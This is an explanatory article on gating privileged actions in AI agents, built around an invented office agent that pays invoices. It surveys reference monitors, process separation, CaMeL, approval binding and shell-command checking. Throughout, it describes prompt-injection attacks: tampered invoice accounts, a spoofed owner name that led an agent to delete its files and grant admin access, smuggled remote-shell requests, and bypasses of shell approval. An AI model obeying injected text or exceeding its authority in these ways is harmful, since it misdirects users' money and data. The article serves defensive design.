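# Single entry points for privileged actions in AI agent software

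## What is a single entry point for privileged actions?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step towards a goal and ordinary code carries it out. Privileged actions are steps that have effects outside the agent's own reasoning and need someone's authority, such as sending money, changing files, running commands or passing data over a network. A single entry point, or gate, is the one component through which every privileged action must pass. It checks each proposed action against a policy (the rules for allowing it, refusing it or referring it to a person) before the action can take effect.

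The idea of a single entry point comes from work on shared computers in the early 1970s, about fifty years before AI agents. Most of the original requirements for one still apply.

### The agent loop

A language model produces only text, so it relies on an application to carry out actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the process. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools, each with a name and a schema for its arguments. The model replies with an answer or a structured call containing a tool name and arguments. The application runs the operation with those arguments and sends the output back in its next request. This repeats until a reply contains no call. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence in five steps and also has the application execute the calls.

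A tool call is therefore a proposal, which the code around the model, called the harness, may or may not carry out. *When Agents Fail* (2026) uses *y* for the model's output and *a* for the action the harness executes, and allows for one output leading to no action or to several. A gate belongs between the two, after the model outputs *y* and before the harness executes *a*.

Some tools, such as web search and code execution, are an exception because Anthropic runs them on its own servers and usually completes the work before the application sees the response. A gate inside the application cannot control individual calls to these tools. The application can only decide whether to enable each tool.

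### An office agent

One small invented agent will serve as the example throughout. It works in the office of a company and has three skills, a skill being a packaged unit of instructions or code for one kind of task:

- `summarise_inbox` takes messages that the agent program has fetched and returns a short digest. It needs no privileged action.
- `pay_invoice` prepares payments to suppliers.
- `update_site` prepares changes to the company's website.

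The planner is the model and the surrounding code that chooses what to propose. It picks among the skills, none of which can pay, write or send anything. The skills call a gate named `submit`, which sits in front of the executor, the component that has the authority to act. The executor's three functions are `send_payment`, `write_file` and `http_post`, which sends data to a web address.

Whether an operation is privileged depends on both its name and what it touches. A `write_file` call matters much more when it writes to the folder that holds the public website than when it writes to a scratch folder that the agent empties every night. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a runtime control for agent skills, therefore keys its ledger to the resource and the class of action rather than to the skill that makes the request. Reading can be privileged too, because a request that fetches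 a web page also sends out information, even if only the address.

### Why a written instruction is not a gate

The simplest safeguard is a sentence in the model's instructions, such as "Never pay an invoice above €2,000 without asking." This may well change what the model proposes, but it doesn't affect what the executor does with a proposal that ignores it. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, where instructions shape what the model tries and the program around the model enforces the permission rules.

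The weakness goes deeper than a model's occasional mistakes. An agent reads emails, web pages and files that strangers wrote, and prompt injection is text in such material that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Inside the model nothing marks off the company's instruction from the stranger's, since both arrive as tokens, the pieces of text from which the model predicts the next piece. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a component with privileges that someone without them can talk into using them. The NCSC's advice is to reduce the risk and the impact, on the view that no complete fix is available. (Measurements of how often instructions fail belong with the discussion of what a gate must check.)

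### The system call as a comparison

Operating systems faced a similar problem long ago. A word processor cannot write to the disk by itself, so it makes a system call, which is a request to the core of the operating system. The core checks whether the user may write to that file, then writes to it.

The underlying hardware makes this work. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a processor with a single bit that marks whether privileged code is running. An ordinary program can change this bit only by switching it on with an instruction that also jumps to a planned entry point in the supervisor, the part of the system that controls the rest. The program therefore cannot gain the privilege and jump somewhere else.

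Although the call from `pay_invoice` to `submit` looks much like a system call, `submit` may be an ordinary function, in which case the processor does not force other code to call it. Designers then have to enforce its use by other means. They have put gates in the harness, in separate services and, in *AgentBouncer* (2026), at the system calls themselves.

### The reference monitor

The criteria for a gate come from a panel that advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. As Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported, barriers around the machine were no help against a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run programs of his own. The defence had to sit in whatever controlled the running of programs. The panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes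 to other programs, data or devices against a list of what it may do for that user. An implementation had to meet three requirements:

1. It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the check, the check is worth nothing.
2. It must run every time. If designers suspend it for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and the other two requirements then apply to them.
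3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases and always runs.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system of the day, GCOS III on the HIS 635 computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program relied on the GCOS supervisor for input and output. Most of the supervisor ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not run every time. If GCOS III as a whole is counted as the monitor, it fails the size requirement, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. The same objection applies to an agent framework whose makers declare the whole code base to be the gate.

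The threat also carries over to agents with little change, except that a planner that may have read hostile text replaces the hostile user at a terminal. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent policies, therefore aims to have the monitor block a call that violates the policy even when the agent proposes it deliberately.

### Four principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles, and four of them bear directly on a gate.

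Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which are easy to forget because no user is at work then. The principle also calls for a reliable way to identify where each request comes from, and for scepticism towards designs that save time by reusing earlier decisions, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. *AgentBouncer* saves time this way by keeping its decisions for the rest of an agent's run, and it can extend permission for one resource to everything under the same parent. The time saved may be worth the risk, but reviewers should check this part of the design carefully.

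Least privilege means that each program has only the powers its job requires. This limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs to audit when investigating how a power could have been misused. If only the executor holds the bank credential, someone auditing a wrong payment doesn't need to check the code of `summarise_inbox`.

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. This matters for security because normal users do not try improper access paths, so normal use does not reveal a mistake that opens one. An office agent could pay invoices correctly for a year with such a mistake in its code. Finding it takes line-by-line inspection, which is practical only for small code.

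Fail-safe defaults means that access is refused unless there is a reason to permit it. A mistake in a list of permitted actions tends to block something legitimate, which users soon report, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, perhaps unnoticed. A gate should therefore fail closed, so `submit` refuses the payment when the supplier register does not respond.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a breach is a sign of possible trouble and a reason for careful review.

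### What the gate depends on

A gate depends on other parts of the system. The trusted computing base is the set of all parts that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. In the office agent, it contains `submit`, the executor, the policy, the supplier register that the policy relies on, and the underlying language runtime and operating system. The planner and the skills should stay outside it, so that the policy still holds if they are wrong or under an attacker's influence.

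Drawing this boundary accurately tends to make it larger. The agent program keeps one connection to the service that runs the model and another to the mailbox. Neither passes through `submit`, and by the panel's second requirement the code that holds them is part of the security apparatus. *Agenra* states that its monitor has a core with machine-checked proofs, but that the compiler, the runtime and the path that carries calls to the monitor must still be trusted, and that a compromised directory can still supply a wrong address even when the monitor follows its rules. Configuration files also belong inside the boundary. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) uses the term protected path for files, such as settings and tool-server configuration, that no tool may write without the person's involvement. If `update_site` could get the policy file rewritten, `submit` would enforce the new version.

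Code outside the boundary usually gains power it should not have through ambient authority, which is power it has merely because of where it runs, not because someone granted it for a task. A skill that runs under an employee's account can normally open any file or connection that the account can, even if its task doesn't require it. The alternative is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a named object. Code without the ticket cannot access the object. The intact office agent gives its skills no ambient authority over anything that matters. They have no bank credential, no write access to the website's files and no network connection of their own.

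### Deciding and enforcing

A gate does two jobs that are easily confused. It decides whether to allow a proposed action, and it enforces that decision by ensuring that the action happens only if allowed. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* makes the same distinction for operating systems, separating the specification of who may do what from the monitor that enforces it.

Deciding whether to allow an action and enforcing that decision can fail separately. A skill might reach the bank without being checked against a sensible policy, or a perfectly enforced policy might permit payment to anyone. Different kinds of component can also handle the two tasks. When a request falls outside its prepared profile, *AgentBouncer* asks a language model whether to allow it, while ordinary code blocks or releases the system call. The decision is then as fallible as the model, but the code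 that enforces it doesn't share the model's fallibility.

*Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) proposes a gateway that holds every company tool and rejects any call that isn't labeled as risky or not risky. The gateway ensures that every call it accepts has a label, but the model that proposes the call also chooses the label. Only calls labeled risky wait for a further judge, so an attacker who has steered the model may be able to make it label a risky call as not risky and avoid that check.

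### One invoice payment

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for €1,240.

1. The agent program gives the model the text of the message. The model chooses `pay_invoice` and fills in the supplier, the amount and the invoice number.
2. `pay_invoice` puts these into a proposal for `send_payment`, with an identifier of its own, and hands it to `submit`. So far the proposal is only data, and nothing has happened at the bank.
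3. `submit` compares the proposal with the policy. In this company the supplier must be in the register, the amount must be under €2,000 and the invoice must be unpaid. A larger amount would go to a person for approval.
4. All three conditions hold, so `submit` passes the proposal to the executor. The executor calls `send_payment` with the values that `submit` checked, and the money moves.
5. The bank's confirmation goes back to the skill and then to the model as the result of the tool call, and the model tells the user that the invoice is paid.

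If the supplier had been missing from the register, the process would have ended at the third step with a refusal, which the model would receive like any other result. The model might then ask the user to register the supplier. The identifier makes the process auditable. *Agentao* (2026), a harness that also separates choosing an action from executing it, depends on stable identifiers to match each permission decision with the output and the later record. Without them, an auditor would have a list of approvals and a list of payments but no reliable way to match them.

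### Three claims about a gate

A developer who says that an agent has a gate may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

**A gate exists.** Anyone can confirm this by finding `submit` in the code and watching it refuse a payment to an unknown supplier.

**All code should go through the gate.** This is a convention that the guide for skill authors requires and reviewers check for. The gate's log can't confirm compliance, because actions that bypass the gate leave no entry. *Kairos* (2026) makes this criticism of monitors placed where the harness dispatches tools, since they detect only the actions that an agent declares. *Kairos* places its own monitor at the boundary of an isolated environment.

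**No code can avoid it.** This property, called complete mediation, must hold for every path to a privileged action, including paths nobody has thought of. Anthropic does not claim it for Claude Code's rules on shell commands. Such a rule matches the text of a command, and the documentation warns that it "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the same program can be started by a command written differently. Similarly, restricting the agent's web-fetching tool does not block network access if shell commands can still reach the network. Failed attacks do not prove complete mediation either. Anderson held that when testers find no way in, the system's security is unknown.

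For the office agent, the third claim depends on the skills having no network connection of their own. If an upgrade gave `update_site` one, the claim would be false, even though `submit` would still be there, the guide would still require it, and the log would look the same as before.

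## How do agent systems separate planning from execution?

The barrier between the code that plans and the code that acts determines whether a skill such as `update_site` can get its own network connection. This barrier can be anything from a rule in a style guide to a second computer. Developers can also separate data by keeping text from untrusted sources away from the model that makes the plan.

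The separation between planning and execution has to be stronger if an attacker can run code in the planner than if they can only steer the model. Often an attacker has only steered the model with injected text, and the model can then propose any tool call the harness accepts but do nothing else. An attacker's own code can get into the planner's process through a programming error, a malicious skill or a tool that runs code the model has written, and it can then try anything the process is able to do.

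### Conventions and modules

The weakest form of separation is a coding convention. All the office agent's code is in one program, and the guide for skill authors tells them to call `submit` and never `send_payment`. A steered model that can only choose among the three skills still goes through `submit`, provided every author followed the guide. But hostile code in the program can call `send_payment` directly or read the bank credential from memory.

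Keeping tool definitions and execution code in separate modules makes mistakes less likely. Agent OS Kernel, a library that checks an agent's tool use against a policy, defines tools without including any code that could run them. Registered providers hold that code, and the documentation describes `kernel.submit()` as the only way to reach them. The library blocks any action the policy doesn't allow and logs each decision in one record. A skill author can't accidentally skip the check, because a tool definition does nothing by itself.

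The makers also claim there is "no bypass path", which is plausible for tools defined the library's way. However, Python does not enforce boundaries between modules, so code in the same process can normally import the provider directly or open a connection with the standard library. The design therefore helps against injected text and careless authors, but gives little protection against hostile code.

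### Separate processes: the OpenSSH model

An operating system enforces boundaries between processes that run under different user identities. The standard example of using these boundaries is OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they split the OpenSSH server in two.

The original server handled each connection in a process with superuser privileges, which it needed to sign with the server's private key, check passwords and open terminals. An attacker could exploit a bug in that process to take over the whole machine without logging in. In the new design, an unprivileged child process handles all network traffic. Until the user logs in, it runs under an otherwise unused identity, with an empty directory as its entire file system. A privileged parent process, called the monitor, waits for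 the child's requests.

Much of the protection comes from the interface between them:

- Requests are small and have fixed types.
- The child asks for results and never for secrets. It can request a signature, for example, but the interface has no request that returns the private key.
- The permitted requests change as the login proceeds. At first the child may make only two, each of them once. If it makes a request that is not permitted at that point, the monitor shuts down.
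- The monitor does not take the child's word that a user has logged in. It checks the password itself, and where the login uses a challenge, it remembers the challenge it issued and verifies the response.

Provos and colleagues assume that an attacker can gain complete control of the child and make any system call that the child's identity allows. The attacker can then open local network connections, collect some information about the system and use up its resources. The attacker can also send malformed requests to look for bugs in the monitor, so the monitor's interface needs a careful audit. After login, the child has the user's own rights, and so does an attacker who controls it.

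The split left about a quarter of OpenSSH's own code running with privilege, or a third counting external libraries. It required changing about 950 of 44,000 lines and adding some 3,000. Provos and colleagues list five known security flaws whose damage it would have limited, including some that nobody knew about when they built it. Logging in without compression took 0.774 seconds with the split, compared with 0.767 before.

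In the office agent, the same design would put the planner and skills in a process with no bank credential and no network access. The connections to the model service and the mailbox would also have to move out of that process, since either could be used to leak data. Hostile code in the planner could then do little to the bank account except send payment requests to the executor.

The comparison with OpenSSH is weaker for those requests. The monitor can check whether a password is correct, but a payment request from a steered planner looks exactly like a legitimate one, so the executor needs other information to tell them apart.

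### Separate machines

The two OpenSSH processes share an operating system, and Provos and colleagues assume that its system call interface is secure. Putting the executor on a separate machine removes this dependence. Even an attacker who takes over the planner's whole machine can reach the executor only through the network messages it accepts.

An attacker who takes over the planner's machine gets every credential stored on it, including the one that identifies the planner to the executor, and can send well-formed requests as the planner. If the same administrator account can log in to both machines, running the executor on a separate one may add very little protection.

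### Fixing the plan before reading

Injected text can reach the agent without breaking any of these boundaries, because it arrives as data through channels that have to stay open for the agent to work. In the usual agent loop, any email that the office agent reads can change what the agent does next.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a version of plan-then-execute in which the planner writes the complete list of steps before any tool fetches outside material. The executor then works through the list, and text in an email can't add a step to it. The paper also recommends giving the executor only the tool for the current step, so that it can't send an email while it is adding up a total.

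Some common variants weaken this separation. If the executor is an agent that reads results and chooses tools within a step, injected text can steer it as far as that step's tools allow. The planner may also revise the plan after a failure, and if it reads the tool results first, the new plan is as exposed to injected text as the ordinary loop.

Even an unchanged plan protects only the choice and order of actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an assistant that must email today's schedule to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry can't make the assistant send another email, but it can change the contents of this one.

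### Two models

Many tasks require a model to read untrusted text, for example to find the amount on an invoice. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models for this. A privileged model can use tools and sees only trusted input. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

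To summarise an email, the privileged model sends the controller a request to fetch it. The controller stores the text as `$VAR1` and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`, which the controller gets from the quarantined model and stores as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display `$VAR2` to the user. It receives neither the email nor the summary. Willison makes an exception for answers that the controller has verified to be one of a fixed set of categories, which the controller may pass on to the privileged model.

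He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes a flaw in the pattern that he had previously missed. In his example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address, and hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the wrong person while still following its plan.

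### CaMeL step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (2025) to fix this. It keeps the two models, turns the plan into a program and tracks where each value came from. If a user told the office agent to pay the invoice that a supplier called Bakker sent today, a plan in CaMeL's manner might look like this:

```python
message = get_latest_email(sender="Bakker")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model(
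    "Extract the account, amount and number", message, Invoice)
send_payment(invoice.account, invoice.amount, invoice.number)
```

Following the description by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, the system would handle it as follows:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen the email and never will.
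2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the plan. The privileged model can't call a tool except through it.
3. The interpreter fetches the email and attaches tags that record where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they describe a value and, unlike Saltzer and Schroeder's tickets, don't give their holder access to anything.
4. The quarantined model reads the email and fills in the fields of `Invoice`. An injected instruction can put wrong values in those fields, but it can't call a tool.
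5. The interpreter records that `invoice` derives from `message`, so the tags carry over.
6. Before `send_payment` runs, the interpreter calls a policy, which is a Python function that receives the tool, the arguments and their tags. It allows or denies the call and gives a reason. A company could require the account number to come from its supplier register, and the policy would then deny this payment because the number came from an email.

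The interpreter is therefore the gate. If nobody writes a policy, the sixth step lets everything through and CaMeL protects only the plan. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a machine-checked analysis, an injection cannot add a call, but it can still make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer.

The same analysis finds a gap in tags that follow only data. Suppose a plan takes one action if a confidential note contains a 1 and another if it does not. The choice of action reveals whether the note contains a 1, but the tags miss this because neither action contains a confidential value. The tags therefore have to follow control flow as well. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL's split in a formal language with a guarantee of this general kind, namely that changes to data labelled untrusted cannot influence any value that tests as trusted.

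### What CaMeL achieves and costs

The 2025 paper claimed that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks and 35 attacker goals. *SecureClaw* (2026) later ran the released CaMeL code on AgentDojo through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, which supports the claim about security, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw, the rival defence that the 2026 paper introduces. Because competitors wrote the adapter, it may have held CaMeL back, so the score of 29 is best treated as the result of one configuration.

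The CaMeL paper acknowledges other drawbacks. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who see too many approval requests start to approve everything. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three more gaps: the system trusts the user's first prompt, an attacker can manipulate its output, and information can leak through side channels.

Another gap appears when agents call other agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL. One agent read a database, and the coordinating agent put a summary of the results into its instruction to the messaging agent. The summary included a hostile sentence from the database. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user, so it planned an extra email to the attacker. Each agent kept to its plan, but the messaging agent had based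 its plan on untrusted text.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects an instruction that depends on any tool's output. They tested it with a version of AgentDojo for several agents, using 949 attacks for each model and setting and no policies at all:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
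|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two models.

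GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL brought only drawbacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as an argument against CaMeL, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and attackers who adapt have succeeded against every frontier model in a large trial. The choice depends on whether a developer needs a guarantee about the plan or can accept a low measured rate of failure.

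CaMeL is harder to use when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation the screen might show. The plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo, and the system kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance. An attacker still couldn't add a step, but could use a fake cookie notice to lead the agent down a branch already in the plan. Policies do little to prevent this, because a click at given coordinates has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

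CaMeL detects a forbidden step only when execution reaches it. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the finished plan into a model of its possible paths and checks that model against rules before any tool runs. One rule is that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without the incident team's approval. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. The translation allows for more loop behaviour than can occur, so the checker may also reject safe plans.

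### Skills: instructions and scripts in one package

Skills cut across both kinds of separation, because a skill can contain text for the model and code for the machine.

The text goes into the planner's context, often with nearly the same standing as the developer's instructions. In a design like CaMeL, a hostile sentence in that text would start out on the trusted side, without having to arrive by email. The scripts may run through the agent's general command tool, under the agent's account and with all of its ambient authority. A gate in the harness then checks only the command that starts the script, so approving that command can let the script do anything the account can do.

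Some designs limit the model's role in a skill to making a typed request. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (Peilivanidis, 2026) presents Skillware, a format in which each skill has a list of typed inputs, fixed Python code, instructions and tests. The model chooses a skill and fills in the inputs but never writes code. The skill checks the inputs before it runs, and it does not perform an irreversible action unless the call includes `confirmed: true`.

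This prevents malformed requests and improvised code, but the fixed code still runs inside the host program and can use all of that program's authority, so somebody has to review each skill. A steered model can also fill in the confirmation, unless the host program sets it after a person agrees.

The office agent takes this separation further, since its `pay_invoice` skill contains no code that makes payments. The skill can therefore run in a process with no credentials, so a hostile skill author could propose a bad payment but not make one.

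### When a request crosses the split

Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, 2026) tested what happens when one component passes a request to a more privileged one. They built comparable agents in four frameworks (LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw) and ran twelve attack experiments, all with one small model, gpt-4o-mini. They counted an attack as successful only if its unauthorised effect occurred.

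One experiment used a planner that could only read maintenance requests and an executor that could run shell commands. The planner's free-text instructions went to the executor unchecked. A vague request for a remote maintenance session led to a harmless remote-login command, which a simulated shell ran. A second request openly asked for a connection that would give an outsider control of the machine's command line. The planner passed this on too, and the command reached the executor, but a detector at the execution interface recognised the type of command and blocked it before the operating system did anything. Results were similar in all four frameworks.

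The planner had no shell but didn't need one, because the executor would follow its instructions. The detector prevented the damage by looking for a dangerous kind of command, but it did not check whether anyone had authorised remote access.

In another experiment, a component without file access decoded a hidden instruction, and the system forwarded the result, unchecked, to an executor that could create files. The executor created the attacker's file in three frameworks, but in LangChain a decoding error gave the file the wrong name.

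A third experiment compared the same kind of workflow with and without an authorisation check. Hostile text in a project summary claimed administrative authority and asked for a protected file. Without the check, the more powerful agent in every framework read the file and disclosed its secret in a report. The protected version added a stage that checked whether the agent passing on the request had the right to delegate it. This stage removed the requested action, and no framework disclosed the secret.

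Lazer and colleagues report the outcome for each framework in these three experiments but give no success rates, and a newer model might refuse more of the requests. The researchers also added checks to the protected versions, so the results can't be used to rank the frameworks. They show, however, that an unauthorised request can get through despite a split between components.

Separating the planner from the executor keeps credentials away from the planner and sends its requests through a point where they can be checked, even if no authorisation check is made there. A fixed plan also limits which actions can occur. Neither measure can establish that a particular request is legitimate. If an attacker has changed the account number in Bakker's invoice, an office agent with separate processes and a fixed plan will still pay €1,240 into the attacker's account unless `submit` compares that number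 with the supplier register.

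## What must the gate check between a proposal and its effect?

Comparing the account number with the supplier register is only one of the checks Bakker's invoice needs. After `pay_invoice` proposes a payment, `submit` runs eight steps before any money moves, and each step prevents a specific failure.

| Step | What happens to the invoice | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | `submit` turns the proposal into a request with one payee, one amount and one invoice number, and refuses unknown fields. | A second payee in an extra field escapes the policy but still reaches the bank. |
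| Resolve | It replaces the name "Bakker" with one entry in the supplier register, including the account. | The policy accepts the name, and the executor pays whatever account came with it. |
| Identify | It adds the employee for whom the agent is working, taken from the login. | Anyone who can write to the agent can claim to be the finance manager. |
| Evaluate the policy | It checks that the supplier is registered, the invoice is unpaid and the amount is under €2,000. | A well-formed payment to anyone goes through. |
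| Obtain approval | It asks a person about larger amounts. | Large payments go out without a human decision. |
| Bind | It ties the permission to this exact request, for one use. | The agent can change the request after approval, or pay twice. |
| Execute | The executor repeats the checks that may have gone out of date, then pays. | The money goes to a supplier that the company has blocked in the meantime. |
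| Record | `submit` logs the attempt before the payment and the result after it. | An auditor can't tell which approval led to which payment. |

In Python-like pseudocode:

```python
def submit(proposal, session):
    try:
        request = parse(proposal)                # unknown tool or field: error
        request = resolve(request)               # "Bakker" -> one register entry
        request = identify(request, session)     # the user comes from the login
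        verdict = policy(request)                # ALLOW, ASK or DENY
        if verdict == ALLOW:
            permit = issue_permit(request, verdict)
        elif verdict == ASK:
            permit = ask_person(request, verdict)   # "no" or no answer: error
        else:
            return refuse()
        log("attempt", request, permit)          # cannot write: error
    except Exception:
        return refuse()
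    return execute(request, permit)

def execute(request, permit):
    with lock(supplier_register, permits):
        if (permit.digest != digest(request)
                or permit.used or permit.expired()
                or policy(request) != permit.verdict):
            return refuse()
        permit.mark_used()                       # before the money moves
        result = send_payment(request.account, request.amount, request.invoice)
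    log("result", request, permit, result)
    return result
```

If the person doesn't answer or the log is full, the code never reaches `send_payment`. An error during the payment is harder to handle, because the money may have moved. The log then has an attempt without a result, and someone has to ask the bank. The permit is already used up, but the agent could propose the invoice again and get a new one, so the policy should count an invoice with an unresolved attempt as paid.

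### Typed requests and shell text

A typed request has named fields, each with a fixed type. `submit` can check the account, the amount and the invoice number separately, and nothing else in the request affects the payment. A shell command is text in a small programming language. A gate has to work out what the shell will do with that text, but the shell may interpret it differently. The program that the shell starts then applies its own rules to its arguments.

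*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested eight production coding agents by sending each command to both the agent's own checker and a real shell in an isolated container. Li counted a violation when the checker allowed a command whose actual effects broke the policy. In some cases, the checker and the shell split the input into commands at different points. In others, they split it the same way, but a program on the list of harmless inspection tools had options that write files or start other programs. Every checker allowed some of the 55 test commands of this kind, from 9 in the strictest agent to 47 in the most permissive. One agent had hand-written checks for 15 programs and still allowed 20 of the 55.

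Bugs that let commands bypass shell approval are common. Li counted 171 public security advisories about them between July 2025 and October 2026, including 113 for one open-source agent, OpenClaw.

Li's ShellPlan reads a command once, turns it into a typed plan and runs that plan without a shell. For about 20 common programs it also lists the permitted arguments, and it refers everything else to a person. Both parts are necessary. An early version without the argument lists still allowed 32 of the 55 commands. The finished version allowed none of 4,174 attack cases. In a test with ten models driving an agent, none of the 90 attacks succeeded with the gate, compared with 62 without it, but the agents completed only 74 of 100 ordinary tasks, compared with 93 without it. Li designed both the defence and most of the attacks, and the guarantee doesn't cover programs outside the list.

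Typed requests help the gate only if the types describe the action. If a tool's only field is a string called `command`, the request is typed, but the gate still has to check shell text.

### Names, identities and totals

A file or recipient can have several names. If `update_site` is called with a path that appears to be in the scratch folder but leads through a link to the public website, a policy that compares text will allow the write. The gate therefore has to resolve every name before applying the policy, and the executor has to use the resolved name.

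Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway called ASU that makes paths absolute, follows links where it can, puts email addresses in a standard form and refuses arguments that a tool has not declared. It allows only one amount and one currency per call, so that two amounts of opposite sign cannot pass the limit by adding up to a small number.

The gate must also check whose authority the request uses, which the conversation can't establish. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a red-team study, in which an outsider changed a chat display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent deleted its own memory and configuration files and gave the outsider administrative access. A gate that takes the user's identity from an authenticated login isn't affected by a display name.

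To enforce some policies, the gate must keep a record of earlier requests. An attacker who knows about the €2,000 limit can have the agent send five payments of €1,900. ASU's default policy requires a new approval after five actions by a user, or a total of $200, within ten minutes.

### Approving one exact request

Suppose Bakker's next invoice is for €2,600, so a person has to approve it. European payment rules offer a model. In a remote payment, the code the payer enters must be linked to the amount and payee the payer sees, and changing either makes the code invalid. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. An approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent can't produce the approval and it is linked to the exact action that will run.

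ASU does this with a digest, a short fingerprint of the request that changes if any part of the request changes. The gateway computes the digest and shows the request on the user's phone. The phone signs a message containing the digest with a key the agent can't reach. The gateway then marks the approval as used and runs its own stored copy of the request. If the agent sends the request again with a different account number, the digests differ and nothing runs.

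Checking that an approval has not already been used matters as much as checking that the action is exactly what was approved. Otherwise, one approval would pay Bakker €2,600 each time the agent requested it. In scripted tests, attacks that changed or repeated an action after approval always succeeded when approvals were not tied to the request, and never succeeded against ASU. A machine-checked analysis of the protocol supports the same conclusion about tying approvals to requests and allowing each to be used only once. Its guarantee about what the person approved assumes that the person decides from the gateway's description, that the agent can't register its own signing key first, and that the page shows the request accurately.

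*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) binds an approval to a call by storing the complete call while it waits for an answer and resuming from that copy, so the parameters can't change in between. *Approval Laundering* (2026) instead proposes a token that names the user, agent, session, tool, digest of the arguments, scope and expiry time. Those fields tie the token to one request, but preventing reuse also requires a record of the tokens the executor has already accepted.

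Many agent frameworks don't ensure by default that an approved action runs unchanged and only once. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten frameworks and could test whether the approved arguments stayed fixed in eight approval mechanisms. Three kept them fixed, one did so unless someone could write to its stored session, and four let other code or a caller change the action after approval. In five mechanisms, an approval worked twice if someone restored an earlier state of the run. The audit covered the documented defaults, and a careful developer can close several of these gaps.

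Binding doesn't help if the person misunderstands the request. Some systems show the person a description written by the agent, and an attacker who has steered the agent can falsify it. In one test of the Model Context Protocol's form feature, a payment of 10 and a payment of 10,000 to a different account produced identical approval forms. The gate should therefore write the description itself, from the typed request.

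Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. The models refused 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's. With the gateway's description, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The study did not measure how well people do as approvers. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, 47.7% believed that they read permission requests carefully.

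### Time of check and time of use

A gate checks a request before the action takes effect, and if the facts change in between, the action may no longer be permitted. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The gap may last only milliseconds when the decision is automatic, but it can last all weekend when a person has to approve a payment.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives an example close to the office agent's work. Someone approves payment of invoice 4711, and the company then blocks the supplier. A digest can't detect this because the request has not changed. The executor has to check the supplier again just before it pays, as `execute` does in the pseudocode.

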